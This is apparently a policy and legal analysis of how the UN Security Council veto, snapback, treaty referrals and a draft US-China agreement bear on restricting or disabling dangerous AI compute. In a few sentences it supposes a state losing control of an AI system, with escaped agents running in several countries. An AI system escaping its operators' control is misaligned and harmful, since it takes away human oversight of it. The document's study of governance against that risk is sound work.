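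Western governments accused Russia and China of shielding Iran. Russia replied that the resolution behind the nuclear deal had expired in October 2025, so there was no legal basis for the sanctions panel or even the meeting, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). A disputed legal point can therefore give a permanent member a respectable reason to protect a partner.

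An order against AI compute would be particularly vulnerable to this, because outsiders can see a missile test but may need inspectors to learn what a data centre is training. The inspection commission in the model resolution has no end date, so it would not need a renewal vote. But the supply ban expires after a year, and one permanent member could then veto its renewal.

### Why the duty to abstain does not reach Chapter VII

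Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain only on decisions under Chapter VI and Article 52(3), which encourages states to settle local disputes through regional bodies. The drafters left out Chapter VII deliberately. At the San Francisco conference in 1945, smaller states objected to the veto, but the great powers refused to create the United Nations without it. According to Security Council Report, they argued in a joint statement that they could not be expected to take on duties to keep the peace because of a decision "in which they had not concurred". They would also supply much of the force. Requiring a great power to abstain could have committed the UN to a war against that power.

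Governments have largely ignored the duty to abstain even under Chapter VI. Council members observed it eight times between 1946 and 1951, but one scholar counted sixteen violations between 1952 and 1990. In a rare later case, Argentina cited the rule in 1960 when it did not vote on a resolution about Israel's abduction of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory.

A government could try to use the rule by proposing a Chapter VI resolution that recommends inspections of a permanent member's data centres. If the permanent member was a party to a dispute about those data centres, it would have to abstain. But it could claim that no dispute existed and vote anyway. Even if the resolution passed, it would be a recommendation, so it could neither oblige the permanent member to admit inspectors nor permit other states to disable its chips.

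### Five kinds of target state

The chance of a veto and the need for authorization both depend on the target state. The judgements in this table are rough and assume most of the Council already accepts that the AI programme is a threat to the peace.

| Target state | Chance of a veto | Is authorization needed? |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent member | Near certain | Yes, to use force, but force would be reckless anyway |
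| A permanent member's ally | High, unless its protector also fears the programme | Yes, to use force, though the protector may have other means |
| A host to a permanent member's companies | Substantial, from that member or its rivals | Often not, if the operator's home government can order a shutdown |
| An isolated state | Moderate | Yes, for force or a worldwide supply ban |
| A state that has lost control and asks for help | Low | No, for acts on its own territory |

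A veto would block authorization if the target is a permanent member. China and the United States would each veto an order against their own clusters. Neither is likely to accept even general Council limits on the most sensitive systems, since the Center on International Cooperation expects the permanent members that are developing military AI to resist regulation of it.

The veto blocks less than it seems to, however. China and the United States have nuclear weapons, so bombing a data centre in either country would risk nuclear war even with the Council's authorization. Milder methods don't need authorization. The United States, for example, already withholds its best chips from China. Each government can also close data centres on its own territory if its law allows. Restricting the largest AI programmes therefore depends on the host countries' laws and on agreements between those countries.

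The most worrying case is a permanent member that has lost control of an AI system and denies it. Its veto would block authorization however the resolution was worded, and other states could then use force only in self-defence.

Veto protection varies more among the permanent members' allies. Given its record, the United States would very likely veto an order against an Israeli cluster. But North Korea's experience before 2022 suggests that an ally can lose its protection if its technology also frightens its protector. The permanent members tend to dislike the spread of powerful weapons, even to their friends, and they could come to see some AI programmes the same way. Even then, their support for action might not last. China and Russia supported sanctions on North Korea for sixteen years, but in May 2022 they vetoed tougher ones over its missile tests.

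The protector may not need the Council to stop its ally, though. If the United States became convinced that an ally's training run was dangerous, it could stop chip support, withhold military aid or make its case in private. An ally might find it easier to give in quietly than to obey a public order. Other governments that wanted to stop the run would need authorization because they would lack comparable influence.

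The target could also be a state that hosts another country's companies, such as a Gulf monarchy with an American-run data centre. The United States would probably veto a resolution that let other states destroy its companies' property. If the United States itself wanted the site closed and drafted the resolution, China or Russia might veto it, because both object to Western technological dominance and would not want the Council to endorse American shutdowns abroad.

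The United States could often close such a site without a resolution. International law lets a state regulate its own companies' conduct abroad, so Washington could order the operator to stop work. Richardson and colleagues call operators "jurisdictional hooks" for this reason. Their comparison of American and Chinese operators by investment found only American ones in 26 countries and only Chinese ones in eight. But they stress that a legal claim gives a government control only if the company cooperates and the government can enforce its orders. The host state could also take over the building and hire other engineers. A Council order would forbid that, and would make it harder for the host to call the shutdown unlawful intervention.

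An isolated state is the most likely target of an authorization, but it might still escape one, because permanent members also veto drafts over policy when they have no close partner to protect. On 30 October 2026 Russia vetoed an American draft that endorsed Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara and would have closed the UN mission there the following April (Lederer, 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*). Russia's own draft, to extend the mission for a year, then received only three votes in favour, so the United States did not need to veto it. The mission's mandate ran out the next day. A draft on AI could fail in the same way if one side objects to coercion in principle and the other cannot find nine votes for something weaker.

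An isolated state can also gain a protector later. All five permanent members voted for sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010, and in 2026 two of them vetoed the panel that monitored those sanctions. A state with a large cluster would have more to offer a protector than most, since it could share its models or rent out its chips. The best time to seek a resolution would therefore be early, before another country came to depend on the programme, but the evidence of danger would probably be weakest then.

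Isolated states probably have only a small share of the world's AI compute, since much of the compute outside the United States and China is in countries with close ties to one of them. But that share could still include a dangerous cluster.

If a state loses control of an AI system and wants foreign help, its consent makes that help lawful without Security Council authorization. It could invite engineers, ask the vendor to disable the chips or let foreign troops destroy them. If agents had escaped and were running in several countries, each government would have to consent to action on its own territory. A government can also withdraw its consent, or may be so divided that no one knows who speaks for it.

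The Council has sometimes authorized foreign operations that the local government had consented to. In early 1997 Albania's government lost control of much of the country after pyramid schemes collapsed. It asked for foreign troops, and the Council authorized an Italian-led force by fourteen votes to none, with China abstaining. In 2008 the Council unanimously let states pursue pirates into Somalia's waters with the Somali government's consent, and specified that this did not create a general rule. These precedents suggest that permanent members rarely object to helping a government that asks. A similar resolution on disabling AI compute could bind the home governments of the companies involved and keep the operation lawful if the requesting government fell.

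### If the chip suppliers agree, do they need the Council?

Even if the Council could pass an order against an isolated state, a sceptic could call the order redundant, because it would need American support and the United States could by itself cut the state off from most of the world's advanced chips. On this view, the Council could authorize action only where the states that supply chips could act without it.

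An American export ban could be an effective way to restrict a state's supply of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. A state that lost access to American chips could not easily replace them with Chinese ones. American officials can also impose a ban in days, without negotiating a resolution with Russia and China.

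But chips get past American controls. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The mismatch doesn't prove smuggling, but a gap of more than $3 billion is hard to explain as clerical error. At 2025 prices, that much money would buy up to 100,000 H100s, as many chips as are in the cluster that the model resolution would shut down.

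International law does not generally oblige countries on a smuggling route to enforce American export rules. A Council order would oblige them to stop shipments to the target, even if their own companies were profiting. It could also forbid renting the target chips in other countries, whereas American rules, according to Epoch AI, generally allow Chinese customers to use chips outside China, within some limits.

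The Malaysian evidence concerns China, which would veto any such order against itself, so it shows only how another target might get chips. A duty to stop smuggling also has little effect if governments neglect it. North Korea has evaded UN sanctions for years, and since 2024 there has been no UN panel to report on how. An order would probably make smuggling slower and more expensive but not end it. The delay and expense would matter most for a cluster that needs tens of thousands of chips.

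The argument that Council authorization is redundant is weakest when the aim is to destroy compute. The United States could probably bomb a data centre in most countries, but this would be lawful only with the country's consent, in self-defence, or with the Council's authorization.

Some governments will use force without the Council's permission. American and Israeli strikes on Iran started a war in February 2026, and a permanent member later vetoed a draft resolution that sought to end the war, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). But governments that might provide airfields, inspectors or troops may insist on a mandate, as several did over Gaza. An authorization would also commit the other permanent members to the operation's stated purpose, so they would be less likely to treat a strike on the data centre as an attack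 on their interests.

The argument also omits the risk that asking the Council will produce a recorded refusal. Even with American support, China or Russia could veto the order, and any state that then acted alone would do so despite that refusal. In 2003 Britain, the United States and Spain chose not to put their second resolution on Iraq to a vote.

A government that supplies the chips could reduce this risk by ending its own support, which needs no vote, before asking the Council for the worldwide ban and permission to destroy the chips. If a veto followed, the target would already have lost its updates and spare parts.

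## Can the veto be bypassed, or given up in advance?

A government that loses a resolution to a veto can ask another body to approve the disabling, or argue that the veto was unlawful. Governments could also try to persuade the permanent members to accept a rule against blocking such action before anyone knows whose data centre is at stake. Abolishing the veto is not realistic, because Article 108 of the Charter requires all five permanent members to ratify any amendment.

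### The General Assembly

In the summer of 1950 the Council recommended military help for South Korea, which it could do only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. The Soviet delegate returned in August and began vetoing drafts about the war. That November the General Assembly adopted a resolution called Uniting for Peace, by 52 votes to 5 with two abstentions. It lets the Assembly recommend collective measures when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from dealing with an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression. If the Assembly is not sitting, any nine Council members can call an emergency session, and no permanent member can veto the call because it is a procedural decision.

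Governments used this procedure over Ukraine in 2022. On 25 February Russia vetoed a draft resolution deploring its invasion, and two days later eleven Council members voted to call an emergency session of the General Assembly. Russia voted against the session but could not prevent it. On 2 March the Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw, by 141 votes to 5 with 35 abstentions, and Russia ignored the demand.

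Russia broke no new duty by ignoring the General Assembly, because the Assembly can only recommend. The International Court of Justice confirmed in 1962 that only the Council can order coercive enforcement. Some lawyers still think the Assembly can make force lawful by recommending it, since the Charter gives the Council "primary", not exclusive, responsibility for peace. They cite February 1951, when the Assembly found that China had committed aggression in Korea and called on states to keep helping the UN forces there. But those forces were already fighting on the Council's recommendation and in defence of South Korea, so their presence didn't depend on the Assembly.

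Even on the generous view, Uniting for Peace is poorly suited to AI. It mentions armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and an AI programme would probably be neither. For a threat to the peace, it provides for measures short of force.

Those measures could include a chip embargo. In May 1951 the Assembly recommended that states stop shipping arms, oil and other strategic goods to China and North Korea, and it could recommend the same for AI chips if two-thirds of the states voting agreed. Most governments are already free to refuse chip sales to any buyer, so a recommendation would mainly make refusing politically easier for hesitant ones. Article 103 would not give the recommendation priority over other treaties, and it would probably not count as an "obligation" for the exceptions in trade law. It also could not force a rival supplier to join the embargo.

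### Regional organisations

Under Article 53 of the Charter, regional organisations may not take enforcement action without the Council's authorization. A permanent member can veto that authorization, so asking the African Union or the Organization of American States to approve a strike on a data centre would not avoid the veto.

Organisations have sometimes used force without the Council's approval. West African states sent troops into Liberia's civil war in 1990, and the Council praised their efforts two years later. NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999, and the Council voted twelve to three against a draft resolution condemning the bombing. Some lawyers read such reactions as approval after the fact. That reading seems weak for Kosovo, since refusing to condemn an act is not the same as permitting it. A coalition could also hardly plan an attack on the assumption that the Council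 would approve it later.

Economic measures are easier to take without the Council's approval. When American states imposed sanctions on the Dominican Republic in 1960, the Soviet Union argued that the sanctions needed approval under Article 53, but the Council only took note of them. Regional sanctions have since become routine. The European Union could therefore forbid companies under its jurisdiction, though not others, to supply or service a target's data centres. This might matter because a Dutch company makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips.

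### Debating a veto, or calling it unlawful

Since April 2022 the Assembly has had to hold a debate within ten working days of every veto, unless it is already discussing the same situation in an emergency session. Liechtenstein proposed the rule, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. The rule makes a permanent member explain its veto in public, but the veto still stands.

Russia and China ended the Iran sanctions panel by veto in September 2026, and the debate that followed was typical. *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026) reports that Britain's ambassador, Sarah MacIntosh, regretted the vetoes and reminded members that the sanctions still bound them all, but the panel did not come back. A debate about a vetoed AI resolution might embarrass the country that cast the veto, but it would not authorize anyone to disable AI compute.

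Jennifer Trahan, an American international lawyer, argues in *Existing Legal Limits to Security Council Veto Power in the Face of Atrocity Crimes* (2020) that some vetoes are already unlawful. The Charter is a treaty, so a power it creates cannot override a peremptory norm such as the ban on genocide. The Charter also requires the Council to act in line with the UN's purposes and principles, and Trahan thinks this limits how its members may vote. Finally, states have duties under other treaties, such as the duty to prevent genocide under the Genocide Convention. A permanent member that vetoes a measure to stop a genocide may be breaching that duty.

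Critics can reply that Article 27 contains no such exception and that the great powers would not have joined the UN if it had. They can add that the ban on genocide forbids committing it, which a state does not do merely by voting "no", and that the duty to respect the UN's purposes falls on the Council as a body. The argument from the Genocide Convention holds up best against these replies, because a state's duty to prevent genocide doesn't obviously cease to apply when it votes in the Council. But even an unlawful veto would defeat the resolution, since no court can declare it adopted. Trahan suggests that the Assembly ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, which would add pressure without changing the vote.

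The argument covers atrocities, not dangerous technology in general. It could apply to a data centre that an army was using to pick out the victims of a massacre, but it would not apply to a training run, because no peremptory norm forbids one.

France and Britain have joined more than a hundred other states in a voluntary 2015 code of conduct, promising not to vote against credible draft resolutions to stop genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. States could draft a similar pledge for AI, but it would not be legally binding, and the United States and China, which have most of the AI chips, never joined the 2015 code.

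### The Baruch Plan

The permanent members have discussed giving up the veto over a dangerous technology before. On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented a US plan for atomic energy to a new UN commission. An international authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mines to reactors, and would license and inspect all other atomic activities. States that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and no permanent member could use its veto to protect them. The plan would have kept the veto on every other subject.

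Baruch had taken the idea of an authority from a report that Dean Acheson, then under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal had overseen that spring. Their report proposed spreading atomic plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have warning and plants of their own. Baruch thought this plan, which did not rely on punishment, was too weak, so he added the penalties and the clause on the veto.

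The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, and under the plan it would give them up only once the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban first, with existing bombs destroyed within three months and controls arranged later. It also refused any change to the veto. On 30 December the commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution approving the commission's work, and fourteen months later it tested its own bomb.

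The veto clause was only one reason the Baruch Plan failed. Stalin was already building a bomb, did not want foreigners inspecting Soviet industry and expected America's friends to dominate the authority. The plan also required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the Americans still had their weapons. Acheson thought Baruch's talk of punishment added nothing to the treaty and would almost certainly put off the Soviet Union.

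Acheson's objection also applies to AI. If the United States or China broke a promise to limit training, the other would have to decide whether to risk a war, and a different voting rule would not make that decision much easier. The two sides would also start from unequal positions, as they did under the Baruch Plan. The United States hosts roughly seven times as much AI compute as China, so China would see a freeze that kept each side's existing hardware in place much as Stalin saw that plan. A limit on the size of new training runs would be fairer, since it would restrict the leader more.

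### How snapback reverses the veto

In July 2015 the permanent members did accept a narrower version of Baruch's idea. Iran had agreed to restrict its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, in a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto new sanctions. The Council therefore unanimously adopted Resolution 2231, which ended six earlier resolutions on Iran but provided for them to return as follows:

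1. A state in the deal notifies the Council that it believes Iran is failing significantly to keep its commitments. It does not have to prove this to anyone or win a vote.
2. Within 30 days, the Council must vote on a draft that would keep the old resolutions switched off. If no member has proposed one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the draft passes, the relief continues. But any permanent member can veto it.
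4. If it does not pass, the old resolutions apply again as soon as the 30 days are over.

A single permanent member's "no" vote, which can normally block sanctions, could restore them under this arrangement. To prevent that, Iran's supporters would have to find nine votes and avoid a veto. Russia and China presumably accepted this because they wanted the deal and expected it to hold. The arrangement would also lapse after ten years, on 18 October 2025, if nobody had used it.

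The United States was the first to try to use snapback, the procedure in Resolution 2231 for restoring UN sanctions on Iran. It had left the nuclear deal in 2018, but in August 2020 it claimed that it could still use the procedure because the resolution listed it as a participant. The resolution had no provision for a participant leaving the deal. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members rejected the claim, the Council president put no draft resolution to a vote, and the next US administration withdrew the notification that had invoked snapback.

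### Iran in 2025 and 2026

France, Germany and Britain gave notice on 28 August 2025. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June, and Iran had then suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The three governments offered to delay the return of sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington, but its response did not satisfy them.

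As Council president in September, South Korea had to put forward the draft to keep the sanctions lifted, but it abstained in the vote on 19 September. Only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted in favour (Mishra 2025, UN News). The American representative told the Council that the old sanctions would return when the 30 days ended on 27 September, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. A week after the vote, Russia and China proposed extending the nuclear deal for six months, until the following April (Scoop, *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions*, 2025). That draft failed with the same four supporters (UN, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*).

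The table adds two votes from September 2026.

| Date | Body and proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Council: keep sanctions lifted | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed |
| 26 September 2025 | Council: extend the deal by six months | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed |
| 9 September 2026 | Atomic energy agency's board: report Iran to the Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | Passed |
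| 17 September 2026 | Council: renew the sanctions panel | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed |

The Western members did not need their vetoes in 2025, because both drafts fell five votes short of the nine needed to pass. But the sanctions could not have been restored without snapback. Nine members opposed keeping them lifted, and nine votes would have been just enough to pass an ordinary resolution reimposing them, but Russia and China would have vetoed it.

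Russia and China say the sanctions never lawfully returned. They argue that the three European governments skipped the deal's dispute procedure and had themselves broken the deal, for instance by keeping some sanctions that were due to end in 2023. This relies on a principle the International Court of Justice stated in 1971, that a party which disowns its obligations under an agreement cannot claim rights under it. The principle was more convincing against the United States in 2020, because the United States had left the deal, while the Europeans had stayed in it. The text of Resolution 2231 is also hard to argue against, since it makes the sanctions' return depend on a notification and a failed vote, with no step for judging whether the complaint was fair.

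Russia also argues that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. France answers that the old sanctions had already returned three weeks earlier, with the UN secretary-general's acknowledgement, as Anadolu Agency reported. France seems right, because if the sanctions were already back in force, the expiry of the resolution that had lifted them could not remove them.

Winning the legal argument has not been enough to make the sanctions oversight system work. The restored resolutions provided for a committee to oversee the sanctions and a panel of experts to investigate evasion. The Council had to agree on the experts by consensus (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The secretary-general proposed names, but the panel never had any members in the year before the veto ended its mandate. In September 2026 Russia and China again rejected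 the committee's legitimacy and effectively blocked its work (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). After the veto, the United States said it would focus on getting the committee a chair and updating the list of sanctioned people and companies. The Associated Press mentions that France, Germany, Britain and the United States could also monitor the sanctions themselves, as a group of states has done for North Korea.

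By late 2026, the UN sanctions on Iran were legally back in force, but two permanent members treated them as void. Snapback had prevented a veto on restoring the sanctions, but the Council still had to agree on the smaller decisions needed to carry them out. Iran also had about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that inspectors had not been able to check since the strikes of June 2025.

### How a treaty body refers a violation

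A snapback rule for AI would need someone to trigger it. Under Resolution 2231, any state in the Iran nuclear deal could do so, which made it easy for Russia and China to call the move political. A trigger based on findings by a treaty's own inspectors would be more credible, and existing treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons show how such findings might reach the Council.

Inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency report a violation to its director general, who passes it to a board of 35 states. If the board finds that the state is not complying, it calls on the state to remedy the violation and reports the matter to the Council and the General Assembly. The board can decide by a majority, and no member has a veto. Similarly, under the chemical weapons treaty, the executive council or the full conference of members can bring a grave case to the attention of the same two UN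 bodies. The conference can also act on its own, as in 2021, when it suspended Syria's right to vote.

The nuclear agency's board used this procedure on 9 September 2026, its first referral of Iran in twenty years. Russia, China and Niger voted against it but could not block it. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says the Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China can veto anything that follows. In February 2006, Russia and China both voted to refer Iran, and within a year the Council had ordered it to stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions. A referral can put a violation on record and on the Council's agenda, but the 2006 referral led to sanctions because the permanent members already agreed.

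The strikes on Iran also weakened the 2026 referral by giving Iran an excuse to deny inspectors access, a problem that an AI treaty should avoid. Iran's ambassador told the IAEA board that giving inspectors safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", though Iran had an interest in claiming this. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry blamed the attacks for the whole dispute over compliance. A state that bombs a data centre before inspectors have seen it could give the target the same excuse, and might destroy the records of what the chips were doing.

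### Leaving the treaty does not cancel a Council order

A state could also try to escape its obligations by leaving the AI treaty. Under Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a member may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the Council three months' notice, with its reasons, so the Council has time to respond before the withdrawal takes effect.

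North Korea gave three months' notice in 1993 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, suspended the notice a day before it took effect, and announced in January 2003 that only one day remained. The nuclear agency's board referred the case to the Council in February, but the Council issued no binding order until 2006. By then, by its own count, North Korea had been out of the treaty for more than three years. The order still bound it, because a state's duty to obey the Council comes from Article 25 of the UN Charter, not from the treaty. The Charter has no withdrawal clause, and the only state that ever claimed to leave the UN, Indonesia in 1965, came back the next year.

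In September 2009 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1887, which affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty it committed before withdrawing. The Council also promised to consider any notice of withdrawal without delay, and encouraged suppliers of nuclear equipment to reserve a right to take it back if the buyer leaves the treaty or breaks its safeguards agreement. The resolution did not invoke Chapter VII, so its advice to suppliers is not binding.

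That advice may be the most useful part for AI chips. A government that exports them could require the importing government to agree in writing to return the chips, or let the vendor disable them, if it leaves a treaty or exceeds a limit. If the importer broke the terms, a remote shutdown would rest on the importer's consent and would not need Council authorization. The importer could still refuse to return the chips, so the clause would work much better with chips that the vendor can lock. It would also cover only chips sold after governments started using it.

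### An agreement that treats the Council as one step

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in 2025 is the most detailed attempt to design enforcement for a limit on AI training. Its executive council, at first only the United States and China, would decide by consensus, and either country could veto decisions of the technical body below the council. Either could therefore block a surprise inspection of its own sites. To compensate, the draft lets both countries keep watch with their own intelligence services and gives them all the information the technical body collects.

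A state accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the executive council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing AI hardware. Under the draft, these are a last resort, and except in emergencies a state should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

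Under the draft agreement, an appeal to the Security Council is one step before force, but the appeal doesn't have to succeed. Any member could attack if it had "credible evidence" that someone was trying to build superintelligence, even if the Security Council had refused the appeal and the agreement's own executive council had not recommended an attack. The executive council would review the attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

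The draft relies on self-defence under Article 51 as its legal basis, and says the speed and scale of the danger may justify acting pre-emptively. This is its weakest point, because building an AI system is not an armed attack. Scher and colleagues could reply that once a superintelligence attacked, nobody could respond. If they are right about the danger, that is a strong moral argument for acting first. Whether it is also a legal argument is much less clear, because a state could say the same about many weapons its rivals are developing.

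The agreement could also help because its members would be consenting in advance to actions against themselves. But lawyers disagree about whether a treaty can permit force against a government that objects when the force is used. In 1960 Cyprus signed a treaty that let Britain, Greece and Turkey "take action" to restore its constitutional order. Turkey cited the clause when it invaded in 1974, and the Council responded by demanding an end to foreign military intervention. States outside the agreement would not have consented at all, yet the draft also permits attacks on them, including those that have properly withdrawn.

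Council authorization could fill this gap, since it would cover non-members, former members and governments that had changed their minds. It would also prevent whichever state felt most threatened from making the decision alone. The draft lets each member decide, much as the United States claimed in 2003 that any state could judge whether Iraq was in breach. The draft's safeguards would reduce the risk of abuse somewhat by requiring an attacker to publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping, and by forbidding it to use the attack to take territory or change a government.

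Scher and colleagues also suggest ways to make leaving the agreement harder. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or build new chips to stop working unless several countries kept approving them. Neither country could then protect a training run with a veto, because the other could stop it without a Security Council vote. It is hard to imagine either government accepting such strong commitments soon. A hacker or a hostile government could also use a kill switch to shut down a country's lawful AI services.

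### Could a standing resolution bind a permanent member?

If the permanent members agreed on a treaty limiting AI training and wanted the Council to back it, they could have the Council adopt a standing resolution that set out the measures against a violator in advance. Once the treaty's inspectorate found a violation, the measures would take effect after a fixed period unless the Council voted to stop them. The experience with Iran suggests several changes to the 2015 model.

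| Feature | Resolution 2231 on Iran | A standing resolution on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the clock | Any state in the deal | The treaty inspectorate's board, by majority |
| Time for the Council to vote | 30 days | 10 days |
| What happens if it does not vote to stop | Six old resolutions return | A pause order and a ban on supplies take effect |
| Who monitors compliance | Experts the Council had to agree on later | Inspectors who already have their posts and budget |
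| End date | Ten years | None, or automatic renewal unless the Council votes to end it |

The deadline is shorter because a large training run might last two to four months. If the wait were 30 days, a run that the inspectorate reported on its first day could be half finished before the measures began. Resolution 2231 also promised not to apply the returning sanctions retroactively to contracts that companies had signed in the meantime. A resolution on AI should not make that promise for chip support contracts, because an operator could sign a ten-year service contract before breaking the rules.

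Legally, such a resolution could bind a permanent member. Article 25 applies to every UN member, and the permanent members already accept that general resolutions, such as the one on terrorist financing, bind them too. Once the resolution was in force, no permanent member could end it alone, because repeal would take nine votes and any other permanent member could veto it. China could block a repeal sought by the United States, for example, and vice versa.

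The violator would probably object that the Council had never made an Article 39 finding about its programme, and that an inspectorate was triggering coercive measures by itself. The Council would, however, have made the finding in advance, by determining that training above the limit without inspection is a threat wherever it happens. This is a reasonable extension of the Council's general findings on terrorism and weapons proliferation, but it goes further than either, so the question left to the inspectorate would have to be as factual as possible. The Council would also have ten days to disagree.

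The practical obstacles are greater. Each permanent member would have to vote for the resolution or abstain, knowing that other countries might use it against its own companies. If the resolution were triggered, the violator could reject the whole procedure, as Russia and China did over Iran, and it would have far more power to resist than Iran. A supply ban would hurt even the United States, which depends on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines for its best chips, but its existing chips would keep running. Automatically authorizing force would be reckless against a nuclear power and would give states the kind of open-ended permission they abused over Iraq. The standing resolution should therefore trigger only measures short of force.

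Snapback would be more useful against the permanent members' allies. Under the usual rules, a single protector can save an ally by voting "no". With snapback, the protector would need nine votes and no veto from the other four permanent members to stop the measures from returning. In 2025, two permanent members wanted to spare Iran but could not stop the sanctions from legally returning. Snapback would also address the problem of a state that finds a protector later, since the Council would have agreed on the measures before the protector had anything to lose. The protector could still refuse to apply them, and if it made its own chips, it could keep supplying its ally.

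### The American and Chinese channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, during a visit by Xi Jinping to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next due by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House text uses "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese text uses "AI". The two countries also agreed to speed up work on communications between their armed forces in a crisis, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

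The Center on International Cooperation calls the arrangement narrow, which seems fair because the announced AI terms include no training limits, inspections or penalties. Scher and colleagues place a secure channel between American and Chinese officials in the second of six stages on the way to superintelligence. That stage also includes yearly confidential reports on powerful systems and advance notice of large training runs, but the announcement contained neither.

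Cold War history gives some reason for hope. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, and in 1971 they agreed to tell each other immediately about any nuclear accident that could risk war. The first treaty limiting their strategic missiles followed in 1972, after negotiations that began in 1969. The earlier agreements did not cause the treaty, but they got officials used to admitting mistakes to an adversary. An AI channel could do the same, and it would be hard to run without some shared idea of what counts as an incident. A snapback rule would need a similar definition for its trigger.

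The arrangement might also make the United States less likely to use the Council, since it has less reason to bring AI problems there if it can settle them directly with China. Two days before the White House announced the arrangement, Kratsios told the Council that dialogue must not drift toward global governance. Even if the two countries wanted a binding resolution, they would need seven more votes, and Russia could veto it. Russia has no part in the arrangement and objects to the Council as a forum for AI.
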